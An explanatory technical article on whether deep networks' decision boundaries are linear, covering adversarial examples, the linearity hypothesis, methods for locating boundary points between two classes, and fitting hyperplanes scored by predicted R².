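# Are the decision boundaries of deep networks linear? Hyperplane fits on adversarial examples and what they show

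## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and the linearity hypothesis

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which its output switches from one class to another. For a neural network that sorts photographs, the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, so we can't view it directly. Its shape matters because a change too small for a person to notice is often enough to move an image across it. One influential explanation is that deep networks, despite their many layers, respond nearly linearly to their inputs. If that were true in a strong enough sense, their decision boundaries would be nearly flat, which we can test by measuring them.

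### Logits, boundaries and hyperplanes

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an image x is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. The network computes a score fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes is e raised to the difference between their logits, so equal logits mean equal probabilities.

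The pairwise decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where the logits fᵢ(x) and fⱼ(x) are equal and no other logit is higher. The second condition is needed because the cat and dog logits may tie on a picture of a ship, far below the ship logit, without any change in the network's prediction. If g(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x), the boundary is the part of the surface g(x) = 0 where i and j are the two leading classes.

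A hyperplane is the flat version of such a surface. It contains all points x with w·x = c, where w is a fixed list of weights, c is a number, and w·x means w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It is a straight line in two dimensions, an ordinary plane in three, and a flat sheet of 3,071 dimensions in 3,072. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and a point x lies at a distance |w·x − c| / ‖w‖₂ from it, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. If the logits are linear, say fᵢ(x) = uᵢ·x + bᵢ, then the gap is (uᵢ − uⱼ)·x + bᵢ − bⱼ and the boundary is exactly a piece of a hyperplane. The definition of a deep network does not require its boundary to have this form.

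### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made targeted adversarial examples by picking an image x and a wrong class l, then looking for the smallest change r for which the network assigns x + r to l, keeping all pixel values in range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss (its measure of error) for class l, and adjusted the weighting until the network assigned x + r to l. With this method, they got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to classify altered versions of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. Targeted attacks are the natural tool for studying one chosen pair of classes, such as cat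 and dog, because they must end in the chosen class, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class and so crosses whichever boundary is easiest to reach.

Benchmarks limit how much an attacker can change an image. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 lets each of the image's 3,072 values change by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use to store colour. Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74.

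The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples made against it during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already kept a pool of such examples and mixed it into the training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced the computation needed by using a one-step attack to generate new examples continually, and gave these examples half the weight in the training loss. The error rate of one of their digit classifiers on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) briefly reviews later refinements, including attacks of many small steps, a training loss that trades ordinary accuracy against robustness, and synthetic training images from diffusion models.

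Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack may always be found. Networks trained without adversarial training tend to score 0%. In the same study, a standard WideResNet correctly classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

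RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through its entries in July 2026 and found these at the top:

| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
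| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took leading adversarially trained networks and damped the small fluctuations of their internal features around the mean. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, adversarial training of much larger models on web-scale data has reached higher robust accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer by Wu and colleagues reaches 74.97%, within a third of a point of the record, with better clean accuracy (95.76%). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images higher still, at about 90%. People fall short of 100% because some attacks make the image hard for them to recognize too. The robust CIFAR-10 models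 in Bunzel's comparison at this budget average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than standard networks of the same or a similar design.

### From pockets to linearity

Szegedy and colleagues first explained adversarial examples by the strong non-linearity of a deep network's output as a function of its input. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit, and compared them to the rational numbers. There are rationals arbitrarily close to every real number, yet a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. A classifier that was wrong only on the rationals would pass any test on random numbers and still have errors arbitrarily close to every input.

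The picture fitted what they had seen. On two of their networks for handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel produced 100% error, while random noise of size 0.1 produced none. But the picture didn't include a mechanism. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) asks why a deep network would learn a rule as strange as the one about the rationals.

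One of Szegedy and colleagues' own results was also awkward for the pocket explanation. They had attacked linear classifiers on the same digits, and the most lightly regularised one needed an average distortion of 0.062 to bring its accuracy to zero, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two deep networks. It was about as easy to fool as the networks, even though a linear classifier has flat boundaries and no pockets.

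Goodfellow and colleagues, with Szegedy now among them, turned the explanation round: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This is the linearity hypothesis. The argument starts from a single linear score w·x. Add a change η to the input and the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose the budget lets each ηₖ take any value between −ε and ε. The sum w·η = Σ wₖηₖ is largest when each of its terms is as large as possible, which happens when ηₖ has the full size ε and the same sign as wₖ. The best change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and the score moves by

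w·η = ε Σ |wₖ| = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are. For a given m, the shift grows in proportion to n.

For CIFAR-10, n = 3,072. If every |wₖ| is 0.01 (a round number chosen for illustration) and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. Changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign then shifts w·x by 0.0314 × 30.72 ≈ 0.96. If w·x is the gap between two logits, up to a constant, this multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2.6. If the changes are the same size but have random signs, the 3,072 contributions of ±0.00031 mostly cancel. Their average is zero and the typical shift is 0.00031 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, which changes the odds by less than 2%. The aligned change is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective.

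Geometrically, when all weights are equal in size, ε·sign(w) points along w, which is the shortest way to the hyperplane, whereas a random change runs almost parallel to the hyperplane and so hardly approaches it. A flat boundary is therefore enough to reproduce the puzzle that the pockets were meant to explain, in which random noise has almost no effect but a perturbation of the same size in the right direction has a large one.

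Deep networks are not linear, of course, and the extension to them is a hypothesis about how they behave in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that engineers design the common building blocks to be nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The rectified linear unit, for instance, passes positive signals through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If a whole network inherits this behaviour, then the gradient of its loss should play the part that w plays in a linear model, and the change to make is

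η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct class. This attack is the fast gradient sign method. It needs the gradient only once, where Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimisation for every image. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the formula gives the worst change within the budget exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation that is only as good as the tangent to the loss is over the length of the step. To aim at a particular wrong class, a variant that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) covers, one takes the gradient of the loss for that class and steps against it, which raises the probability of the target.

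The method worked well. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and got an error rate of 99.9% from a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% from a maxout network, a deep network with piecewise-linear units. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. How much this says about linearity is less clear. It shows that the gradient at x remains a useful guide over the whole step, but a curved function can also keep rising in the direction in which it first rose. And 0.25 is a generous budget, roughly four times the average distortion that had sufficed against the earlier digit networks. (Goodfellow and colleagues' defence is that the digits are practically black and white, and that people read the altered ones without difficulty.)

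A plot in the same paper gives more direct evidence. It shows the ten logits of a maxout network as ε runs from negative to positive values, starting from one image of a 4. The curves are "conspicuously piecewise linear" in ε, and the network misclassifies the input over long unbroken stretches of the line, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in pockets. However, the plot covers only one line through one image.

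Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, the fact that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one that learned from different data. They proposed that these networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. They tested this on adversarial digits that both the maxout network and a second model got wrong. When the second model was a linear softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When it was a radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a centre, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, but conceded that it is not the only one. The cause of adversarial examples in general is still an open question. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues called the origins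 of adversarial attacks mysterious and listed local linearity as one proposal among several.

### Four claims about linearity

The claim that "networks are too linear" can be about the function g (the difference between two logits) or only about the surface where g is zero. Either claim may apply near a single input or to a pair of classes as a whole.

| | Near one input x | Across a whole class pair |
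|---|---|---|
| **The function is linear** | g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + w·η for small changes η, with a w that may differ from one x to the next | g(x) ≈ w·x − c, with the same w and c for all images of both classes |
| **The boundary is flat** | Boundary points close to x lie near a hyperplane, which may differ from one x to the next | All boundary points between the two classes lie near one hyperplane |

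A linear function has a flat boundary, but so do many non-linear functions. Let g(x) = (w·x − c)·h(x), where h is any smooth function that is always positive. Then g is zero exactly where w·x = c, so its boundary is a hyperplane, but g is non-linear unless h is constant. Its gradient is h(x)w + (w·x − c)∇h(x). On the boundary the second term vanishes and the gradient points along w. Further away the gradient can point almost anywhere, so an attack that follows it from a clean image may well miss the boundary. A good hyperplane fit to boundary points therefore does not confirm Goodfellow and colleagues' claim about the function, and their logit plot does not establish that the boundary is flat.

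A boundary can also be nearly flat around one image without being flat across the class pair. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 100, moving a distance d along a tangent leads to a point about d²/200 from the sphere. The CIFAR-10 budget allows changes of length up to 1.74. Over that distance the departure is only 0.015, so the sphere is effectively flat for an attack. Two images of uniformly random pixels are about 22.6 apart, and over that distance the departure is 2.6, which is more than the longest change the attack can make.

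A network of rectified linear units divides input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so its decision boundary is exactly flat within a region. The two local claims are therefore trivially true close enough to almost any input, and are informative only with a stated radius. For the argument about vulnerability, the relevant radius is the length of the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different linear regions.

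Goodfellow and colleagues' basic argument assumes only that the function is linear near one input, along the direction of the attack. Their account of transfer assumes more, because the same w has to work for many inputs and many networks. Fitting a hyperplane to boundary points from many images tests the claim in the bottom right of the table, that a single hyperplane separates two classes.

### Input space and feature space

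All four claims are about input space, where the coordinates are pixel values. A network also has a feature space, whose coordinates are the numbers φ(x) that reach its last layer. That layer is usually linear, so fᵢ(x) = vᵢ·φ(x) + aᵢ, and the boundary between classes i and j in feature space is the hyperplane (vᵢ − vⱼ)·φ = aⱼ − aᵢ. This follows from the linearity of the last layer alone, so it is true even of an untrained network with random weights.

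In input space, the shape of the boundary depends on φ. Suppose a network's only feature were the squared distance of x from the centre of the cube. Its boundary would be a single point, and therefore flat, in the one-dimensional feature space, but a sphere in input space.

Some reports of linear boundaries concern a network's learned features rather than the pixels. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) trained VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it made no errors on the training images, and then studied cats and dogs, the pair it confused most. Yao reduced each image's 512 last-layer features to the two directions along which the cats and dogs vary most (their first two principal components) and mapped the resulting plane. To colour a point on the map, Yao averaged the full feature vectors of the training images nearest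 to it, put the average through the network's last layer and read off the probability of "cat". For the finished network, the border between cat and dog on this map was "approximately linear". Slightly earlier in training, when accuracy on the training images was already above 99%, the border was blurred and complicated.

Yao found the straight border surprising in a network with so many parameters. Much of the straightness follows from the method, because the linear last layer decides between cat and dog. In the full 512 dimensions, the border was a hyperplane at every stage of training, even when the map looked complicated. The map was blurred where cats and dogs still overlapped on it, because averaging over neighbours mixed the two classes. Towards the end of training, the features of the two classes moved apart until the first principal component alone was enough to classify every training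 image correctly. This separation is evidence about φ, but a network whose cat–dog boundary curves strongly in pixel space could produce the same map.

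## Finding points on the boundary between two classes

Testing whether the boundary between two classes is flat requires points that lie on it. Ordinary images almost never do, because their top two logits are almost never exactly equal. But logits change continuously with the input, so any path between inputs in different classes must cross a boundary. The usual method is to draw a straight line between two such inputs and narrow down where it crosses. A good choice is a line from a clean image to a targeted adversarial example, which is in the chosen class and usually close to the image.

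### The procedure

1. Choose two classes i and j and a trained network, whose weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Collect clean inputs x that the network assigns to class i. The prediction counts here and not the true label, since a cat photograph that the network classifies as a frog starts on the wrong side.
3. From each x, run a targeted attack until the network assigns the altered input x′ to class j.
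4. Join the two by the segment x(t) = x + t(x′ − x), where t runs from 0 to 1, and follow the gap g(t) = fᵢ(x(t)) − fⱼ(x(t)). It is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 1.
5. Find a value of t at which g(t) = 0, by bisection.
6. Compare the other logits at that point, and keep the point only if none of them is higher than the two that tie.

The attack can exceed a benchmark's limit on perturbation size, because the aim is to reach the boundary rather than to measure the network's robustness. Every point on the segment between x and x′ is a valid image, since mixing two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 keeps the values in that range.

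Bisection repeatedly halves the stretch that must contain the crossing. Suppose the crossing is at t = 0.62. At the midpoint 0.5 the gap is still positive, so the crossing lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 the gap is negative, so the crossing lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The gap is negative again at 0.625, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.625. Each halving takes one run of the network and no gradient. After 20 halvings the remaining stretch is 1/2²⁰ of the segment, or about one part in a million. If x′ is 1.74 away from x, the longest change allowed under the CIFAR-10 budget, this locates the crossing to within 0.0000017. For comparison, changing a single colour value by one step out of 255 moves an image by 0.0039. Networks usually run in arithmetic with about seven significant digits, so further halvings add little.

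Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, object to skipping the bisection and using x′ itself, as some earlier studies did, because adversarial examples are close to the boundary but not on it. An attack stops only after the class has changed, so x′ always overshoots, by an amount that depends on the attack's step size and budget. In a hyperplane fit, this overshoot would shift all the points towards class j and scatter them, so a flat boundary could look rough.

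Karimi and colleagues stop their search when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. If the two classes share nearly all the probability, this difference is tanh(g/2), where g is the difference between their logits. For small g that is about g/2, so the logits are within 0.0002 of each other. The point's distance from the boundary depends on how steeply g changes there, so the same probability tolerance allows points farther from the boundary in a network whose logits change slowly. When comparing networks, it is safer to set the tolerance in distance.

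### Third classes and repeated crossings

With ten classes, the line segment from a cat image to a dog image may pass through a region that the network classifies as frog. If the cat and dog logits are equal at a point in that region, the point is not on the boundary between cat and dog, because the frog logit is higher. This is why the last step of the procedure is needed.

Karimi and colleagues' search stops as soon as a midpoint falls in a third class, which is stricter than necessary. A segment that runs from cat to dog, briefly through frog and back to dog contains a valid cat–dog crossing, but the search misses it if a midpoint lands in the frog region. Bisecting on the sign of g avoids this because g also has a sign in the frog region, and only the final point has to pass the check. If that point fails, one can attack again from the same image with a different random start or a smaller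 step, or drop the image.

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) skip this check in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, where they sample boundary points to judge how far to trust explanations of a network's predictions. They state that the segment from an image in class v to its adversarial version in class y must contain a point on the boundary between v and y, but this need not be true with three or more classes. The error does little harm there because their method uses the boundary between y and all other classes combined, which the segment must cross. If they were sampling the boundary between two particular classes, it would put wrong points into the sample.

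Segments fail where a third region is close by, so dropping those images leaves fewer sample points near the places where three classes meet. Readers can't see this gap if a study reports only its successful points, so studies should report the failure rate alongside the fit.

A segment can also cross the boundary several times. Since g has opposite signs at the two ends, it changes sign an odd number of times (not counting points where it only touches zero), and bisection finds one of these crossings, not necessarily the one nearest the clean image. Suppose the crossings are at t = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. At the first midpoint, t = 0.5, g has changed sign twice and is positive again, so the search moves to the upper half and ends at 0.9. This point is on the boundary, but it is 4.5 times as far from the clean image as the crossing at 0.2.

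Scanning the segment first addresses this problem. In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guan and Loew (2020) evaluated their networks at steps of 1/256 of the segment and kept the point whose output was closest to a tie. They note that a binary search is faster. At that resolution, it takes 8 evaluations, while the scan takes about 256. A combined method could scan coarsely for the first change of sign, then bisect within that step. Scanning would still miss two crossings that fall between neighbouring scan points. For networks of rectified linear units, exact methods can list every crossing on a line.

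### Published versions

Published versions differ mainly in the endpoints of the segment. Guan and Loew used two training images of different classes, which requires no attack. They worked with 150 × 150 pixel photographs of cats and dogs, and their networks had only these two classes, so the segment could not pass through a third. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, also joined training images of different classes, and located each crossing by halving the segment ten times.

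Interpolating between two images usually produces a blend of both. Guan and Loew's boundary points look like mixed pictures of a cat and a dog, and when Karimi and colleagues interpolated between pictures of clothing, they got images that contained both a pair of trousers and a pullover. Guan and Loew consider interpolation a good way to sample the part of the boundary close to the data. Karimi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they think a boundary point should resemble a real image, which these blends do not. They argue that the network's behaviour on other inputs matters little in practice.

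Karimi and colleagues' own method, DeepDIG, generates both endpoints for the binary search. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on images of class s. Its loss is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction plus 0.8 times the classifier's loss for the target class t. The output resembles the original image, but the classifier assigns it to t. A second autoencoder, trained with the same kind of loss, takes these outputs and moves them back into class s. The outputs of the two autoencoders lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, and the binary search runs between them. Karimi and colleagues then repeat the procedure with s and t swapped.

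The table compares DeepDIG with the same binary search run between pairs of training images, where each image is paired either at random or with its nearest neighbour in the network's feature space. It gives the percentage of pairs that yielded a boundary point, for the digits 1 and 2 in MNIST and for cars and birds in CIFAR-10.

| Ends of the segment | MNIST, convolutional network | MNIST, fully connected network | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet |
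|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDIG pair | 98.66 | 99.19 | 70.60 | 73.65 |
| Random training pair | 79.33 | 48.48 | 12.06 | 13.96 |
| Nearest training pair | 86.48 | 22.50 | 13.62 | 38.47 |

Karimi and colleagues' explanation is that the regions of the ten classes are intertwined, so the midpoint of a long line between two images easily lands in the region of a third class. DeepDIG's segments are short and mostly avoid this, but more than a quarter of them still fail on CIFAR-10. The generated CIFAR-10 images also lost their colours, although the cars and birds were still recognizable. DeepDIG's boundary points on this dataset therefore lie near washed-out reconstructions, which may be some way from the original photographs.

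Hill and colleagues kept the binary search but replaced the autoencoders with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a set radius. This makes one end of each segment a real image. For every class y, they took 500 training images that the network assigns to y and attacked them without a target. They also took 50 images from each of the other classes and attacked these with y as the target. For each image, they tried radii from 0.0002 to 1 and kept the successful attack with the smallest radius, discarding the image if every attack failed. Sampling the boundaries of all ten CIFAR-10 classes took 220 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The targeted half is essentially the procedure above. The points from the untargeted half would have to be sorted by class before a pairwise fit.

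*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of points that bracket the boundary, without the bisection step. It aims to explain a single prediction, and its data are tables with 6 to 54 columns. The method adds noise to the input to get up to 150 neighbours, then attacks each neighbour until its class changes, raising the attack budget by 0.1 after each failure. A reverse attack then takes the altered point back across the boundary. If there are more than two classes, the reverse attack targets the original class, because otherwise the point might end up in a third. Khadka and colleagues train a linear classifier on the resulting pairs, which are enough for this purpose because the classifier needs labelled points on both sides rather than points on the boundary itself. But the gap within each pair varies with the attack, so the pairs are a poor substitute for located boundary points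 when measuring how far the boundary departs from a plane.

### What the sample leaves out

An attack finds each boundary point by taking a short step from a clean image, so the sample is spread out much as the clean images are and covers only the part of the boundary close to them. Burfitt and colleagues found that even the closest two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by about 0.22 in at least one colour value, which is seven times the benchmark budget of 8/255. If the attacks stay within that budget, every sampled point lies close to the cat or dog image it started from, and the sample has no points in between. Karimi and colleagues run the attack in both directions, which at least samples the boundary near both classes. A sample from cats alone can't show whether the same hyperplane fits the boundary near dogs.

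Whether this is a defect depends on the question. To explain why small perturbations succeed, we need to study only the part of the boundary that they reach. The claim that all boundary points between two classes lie near one hyperplane is much broader, and points near photographs can support it only in that region.

Even there, the sample is sparse. Guan and Loew warn that a few points on a lumpy boundary can line up by chance, making the boundary look simpler than it is. Burfitt and colleagues located 10,000 boundary points for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using lines between training images. The average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, measured by the largest difference in any one value, was 0.385, about twelve times the benchmark budget. The boundary could rise and fall many times between two neighbouring points, on the scale that matters for attacks, without the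 sample showing it. Attacks on nearby images would give a denser sample, but only where the images themselves are dense.

Different attacks on the same network can also produce noticeably different linear models. Khadka and colleagues ran their method with four attacks on the same 18 networks and measured how well the linear classifier reproduced the network's probabilities on fresh points near the input. The average R² (the share of the variation that the classifier accounts for) was 0.906 with projected gradient descent, 0.898 with a variant of DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, 0.880 with the one-step fast gradient sign method, and 0.831 with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. The differences were larger on single networks, and the order could change. On one network for rating cars, HopSkipJump reached 0.926 and the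 one-step attack 0.657. The size of the neighbourhood had less effect. Widening the noise from a radius of 0.2 to 1.0 lowered R² from 0.908 to 0.890, averaged over the four attacks. The data were small tables, and the effect could be weaker or stronger for images.

The attack's budget also affects which boundary points are sampled. Hill and colleagues' list of radii jumps from 0.01 to 0.1, skipping the benchmark budget of 0.031. If an image needs a change of 0.02, the smallest listed radius that works is 0.1, which lets the attack move five times as far as needed and may lead it to a different part of the boundary. Bisection removes the overshoot along the segment, but it can't change the segment's direction. The largest radius, 1, lets the attack turn any image into any other. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing time can lead to sample bias.

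Burfitt and colleagues found another problem with one-step attacks. To estimate how much boundary a network has in a given region, they drew random points there and counted how many the fast gradient sign method could push into another class with a tiny change. In networks trained well past the point of lowest test loss, the gradient of the loss was vanishingly small at many points away from the boundary, and often came out as exactly zero. The attack became much less effective except near the training data. Because a point counts only if the attack succeeds, their estimates are lower bounds, and a weak attack makes the boundary seem smaller than it is. They recommend a different attack for regions far from the data.

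The formula for the loss shows how this can happen. With two classes, the loss for the correct class i is log(1 + e^(−g)), and its gradient is −∇g/(1 + e^g). When the network is confident and g is 20, the denominator is about 500 million. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless it rounds to zero, in which case the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. A targeted attack uses the loss for class j, log(1 + e^g), whose gradient is ∇g/(1 + e^(−g)). At g = 20 this denominator is practically 1. Targeted attacks computed from the logits therefore avoid this rounding problem, although they will still stall where g itself is nearly constant. A sample from untargeted one-step attacks will tend to lack the images the network is most confident about.

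Targeted attacks need larger changes than untargeted ones, since the chosen class is often not the nearest. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the difference on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network they had at each resolution, they compared the mean squared change per value that attacks needed to succeed on 90% of images. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much as untargeted ones when averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target class. They call the increase limited. The increase in distance is smaller, because distance is proportional to the square root of the mean squared change. Targeted attacks move an image about 1.5 to 2 times as far on average, and up to 2.5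 times as far for the hardest class.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also argue that the extra change needed to reach a chosen target class shrinks as images get larger. Their theorem assumes that every class takes up at least a share V₀ of the cube of possible images, which limits the extra distance to at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For ten classes of equal volume this is 0.86, whatever the number of pixels. However, their own measurements show that the images of a class occupy an ever smaller part of the cube as the resolution rises, and in that case the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiments, the gap in mean squared change did shrink at higher resolution, but part of this comes from averaging over more pixels. For the food pictures, their figures imply that the extra distance grew from about 1.7 at 64 × 64 to about 3.2 at 400 × 400.

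Boundary points could be found for every pair of classes. But the points for a chosen pair tend to lie further from the clean images than the nearest boundary does, and since some targets are much harder to reach than others, the points for one pair may lie considerably further out than those for another. If a hyperplane fits one pair of classes better than another, the distance from the clean images to the boundary points is one of the first things to compare.

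## Fitting a hyperplane and scoring it with predicted R²

Once we have boundary points for a pair of classes, we can use linear regression to measure how close they lie to a hyperplane. Regression needs a quantity to predict, so we choose one direction in input space and predict each point's position along it from its position in all the other directions. The score, predicted R², is easy to misread, because a crumpled boundary can score almost 1 and a perfectly flat one can score 0.

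### The regression

Let u be a vector of length 1 and p a boundary point. The point's coordinate along u is s = u·p, and the remainder is z = p − su, which has no component along u. For CIFAR-10, z has 3,071 independent coordinates. We then choose a number a and a vector b, also perpendicular to u, so that

s ≈ a + b·z

with the smallest possible sum of squared errors over all the boundary points. In two dimensions, with u pointing upwards, this is the familiar regression of height on horizontal position.

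If the boundary is a piece of the hyperplane w·x = c, then replacing x by su + z gives s(w·u) + w·z = c. As long as w·u is not zero, we can solve for s:

s = c/(w·u) − (w·z)/(w·u).

This is an affine function of z, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its coordinates. Conversely, if s = a + b·z at every boundary point, then every boundary point satisfies (u − b)·x = a, so the boundary is flat and lies on a hyperplane perpendicular to u − b. The regression misses a flat boundary only if the boundary contains the direction u. If u points up, such a boundary is a vertical wall, where points at many heights s share the same horizontal position z, so no function of z can predict s.

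The prediction error e is measured along u, so it overstates the distance from the point to the fitted hyperplane. The perpendicular distance is |e|/√(1 + ‖b‖₂²).

The choice of u affects the score because real boundaries are at best approximately flat. If the boundary were exactly a hyperplane, almost any u would give an exact fit. Two natural choices are the difference between the average cat image and the average dog image, and the average direction in which the attacks move the images. Either is best computed from images not used in the fit.

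### Why the score needs held-out points

The usual score for a regression is R². If eₖ is the error at point k and s̄ is the mean of s, then

R² = 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE = Σ eₖ² and SST = Σ (sₖ − s̄)².

A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than always predicting the mean scores 0.

R² on the fitted points can be meaningless in a space with this many dimensions. A straight line passes through any two points in a plane, a plane passes through any three points in ordinary space, and some hyperplane passes through any 3,072 points in the input space of CIFAR-10. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so using every cat and dog gives at most 2,000 boundary points, which lie exactly on a hyperplane regardless of the network. Adding points helps only gradually. If the values of s were random and unrelated to z, a fit to 5,000 points would still have an R² of about 3,071/4,999, or 0.61,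 because each of the 3,071 slopes fits a little of the noise.

Predicted R² removes this advantage by leaving out each point in turn, fitting the hyperplane to the rest and predicting the missing point. Write ŝ₍ₖ₎ for the prediction of sₖ from the fit without point k. The sum of the squared prediction errors, PRESS, replaces SSE:

predicted R² = 1 − PRESS/SST, where PRESS = Σ (sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎)².

Predicted R² can be negative, since a bad fit may predict new points worse than the mean does. For the 5,000 random numbers, it is about −1.6.

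The definition seems to call for 5,000 separate regressions, but one is enough. In a least-squares fit, each fitted value ŝₖ is a weighted sum of all the observed values. The weight of sₖ in its own fitted value is the leverage of the point, hₖₖ. Now imagine sliding point k along u until it sits on the hyperplane fitted without it. A point that already fits perfectly doesn't alter the fit, so the fitted value at k is then ŝ₍ₖ₎. Sliding the point back changes its value by sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎ and therefore changes its fitted value by hₖₖ times as much:

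ŝₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎ = hₖₖ(sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎).

Subtracting both sides from sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎ leaves eₖ = (1 − hₖₖ)(sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎), so

sₖ − ŝ₍ₖ₎ = eₖ/(1 − hₖₖ).

If a point has leverage 0.9, its error in the ordinary fit is only a tenth of its error when left out.

Three points on the curve s = 0.5z + 0.25z², where z is the only coordinate, are enough to show the difference. The line that fits them best is s = 0.167 + 0.5z.

| z | s | Value on the line | Error | Leverage | Error when left out |
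|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.333 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.5 |

SST is 0.542 and SSE is 0.042, so R² is 0.92. PRESS is 0.5625, so predicted R² is −0.04. The line closely fits the points used to determine it, but lines fitted with one point left out predict the missing point no better than the mean does.

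Leaving out one point at a time makes predicted R² too high if several points come from the same image, for instance from attacks with different random starts, because the others are still in the fit and make the omitted point easy to predict. Each fit should instead leave out all the points from one image and its near-duplicates.

### More dimensions than points

The leverages of all the points add up to the number of fitted parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 (the constant a and 3,071 slopes). Sample size therefore affects predicted R² even when there are enough points for an ordinary regression. Suppose some attacks fail and the 5,000 training images of one class yield only 3,500 boundary points. Their average leverage is then 0.878, and PRESS would count any bumps that can't be fitted by a hyperplane about 1/(1 − 0.878), or 8.2, times. If the bumps make up 5% of the variance of s,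 predicted R² would be about 0.59. With 10,000 points on the same boundary, it would be about 0.93. Comparing two networks therefore requires equal numbers of points, because otherwise the network whose boundary points are harder to find will look less flat.

With fewer points than parameters, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit every point exactly. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖b‖₂² to the sum of squared errors to penalise large slopes. Any λ above zero gives exactly one solution. The leave-one-out formula still works with the leverages of the penalised fit, because a point with zero error adds nothing to the penalised sum either. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the smallest b that fits every point exactly.

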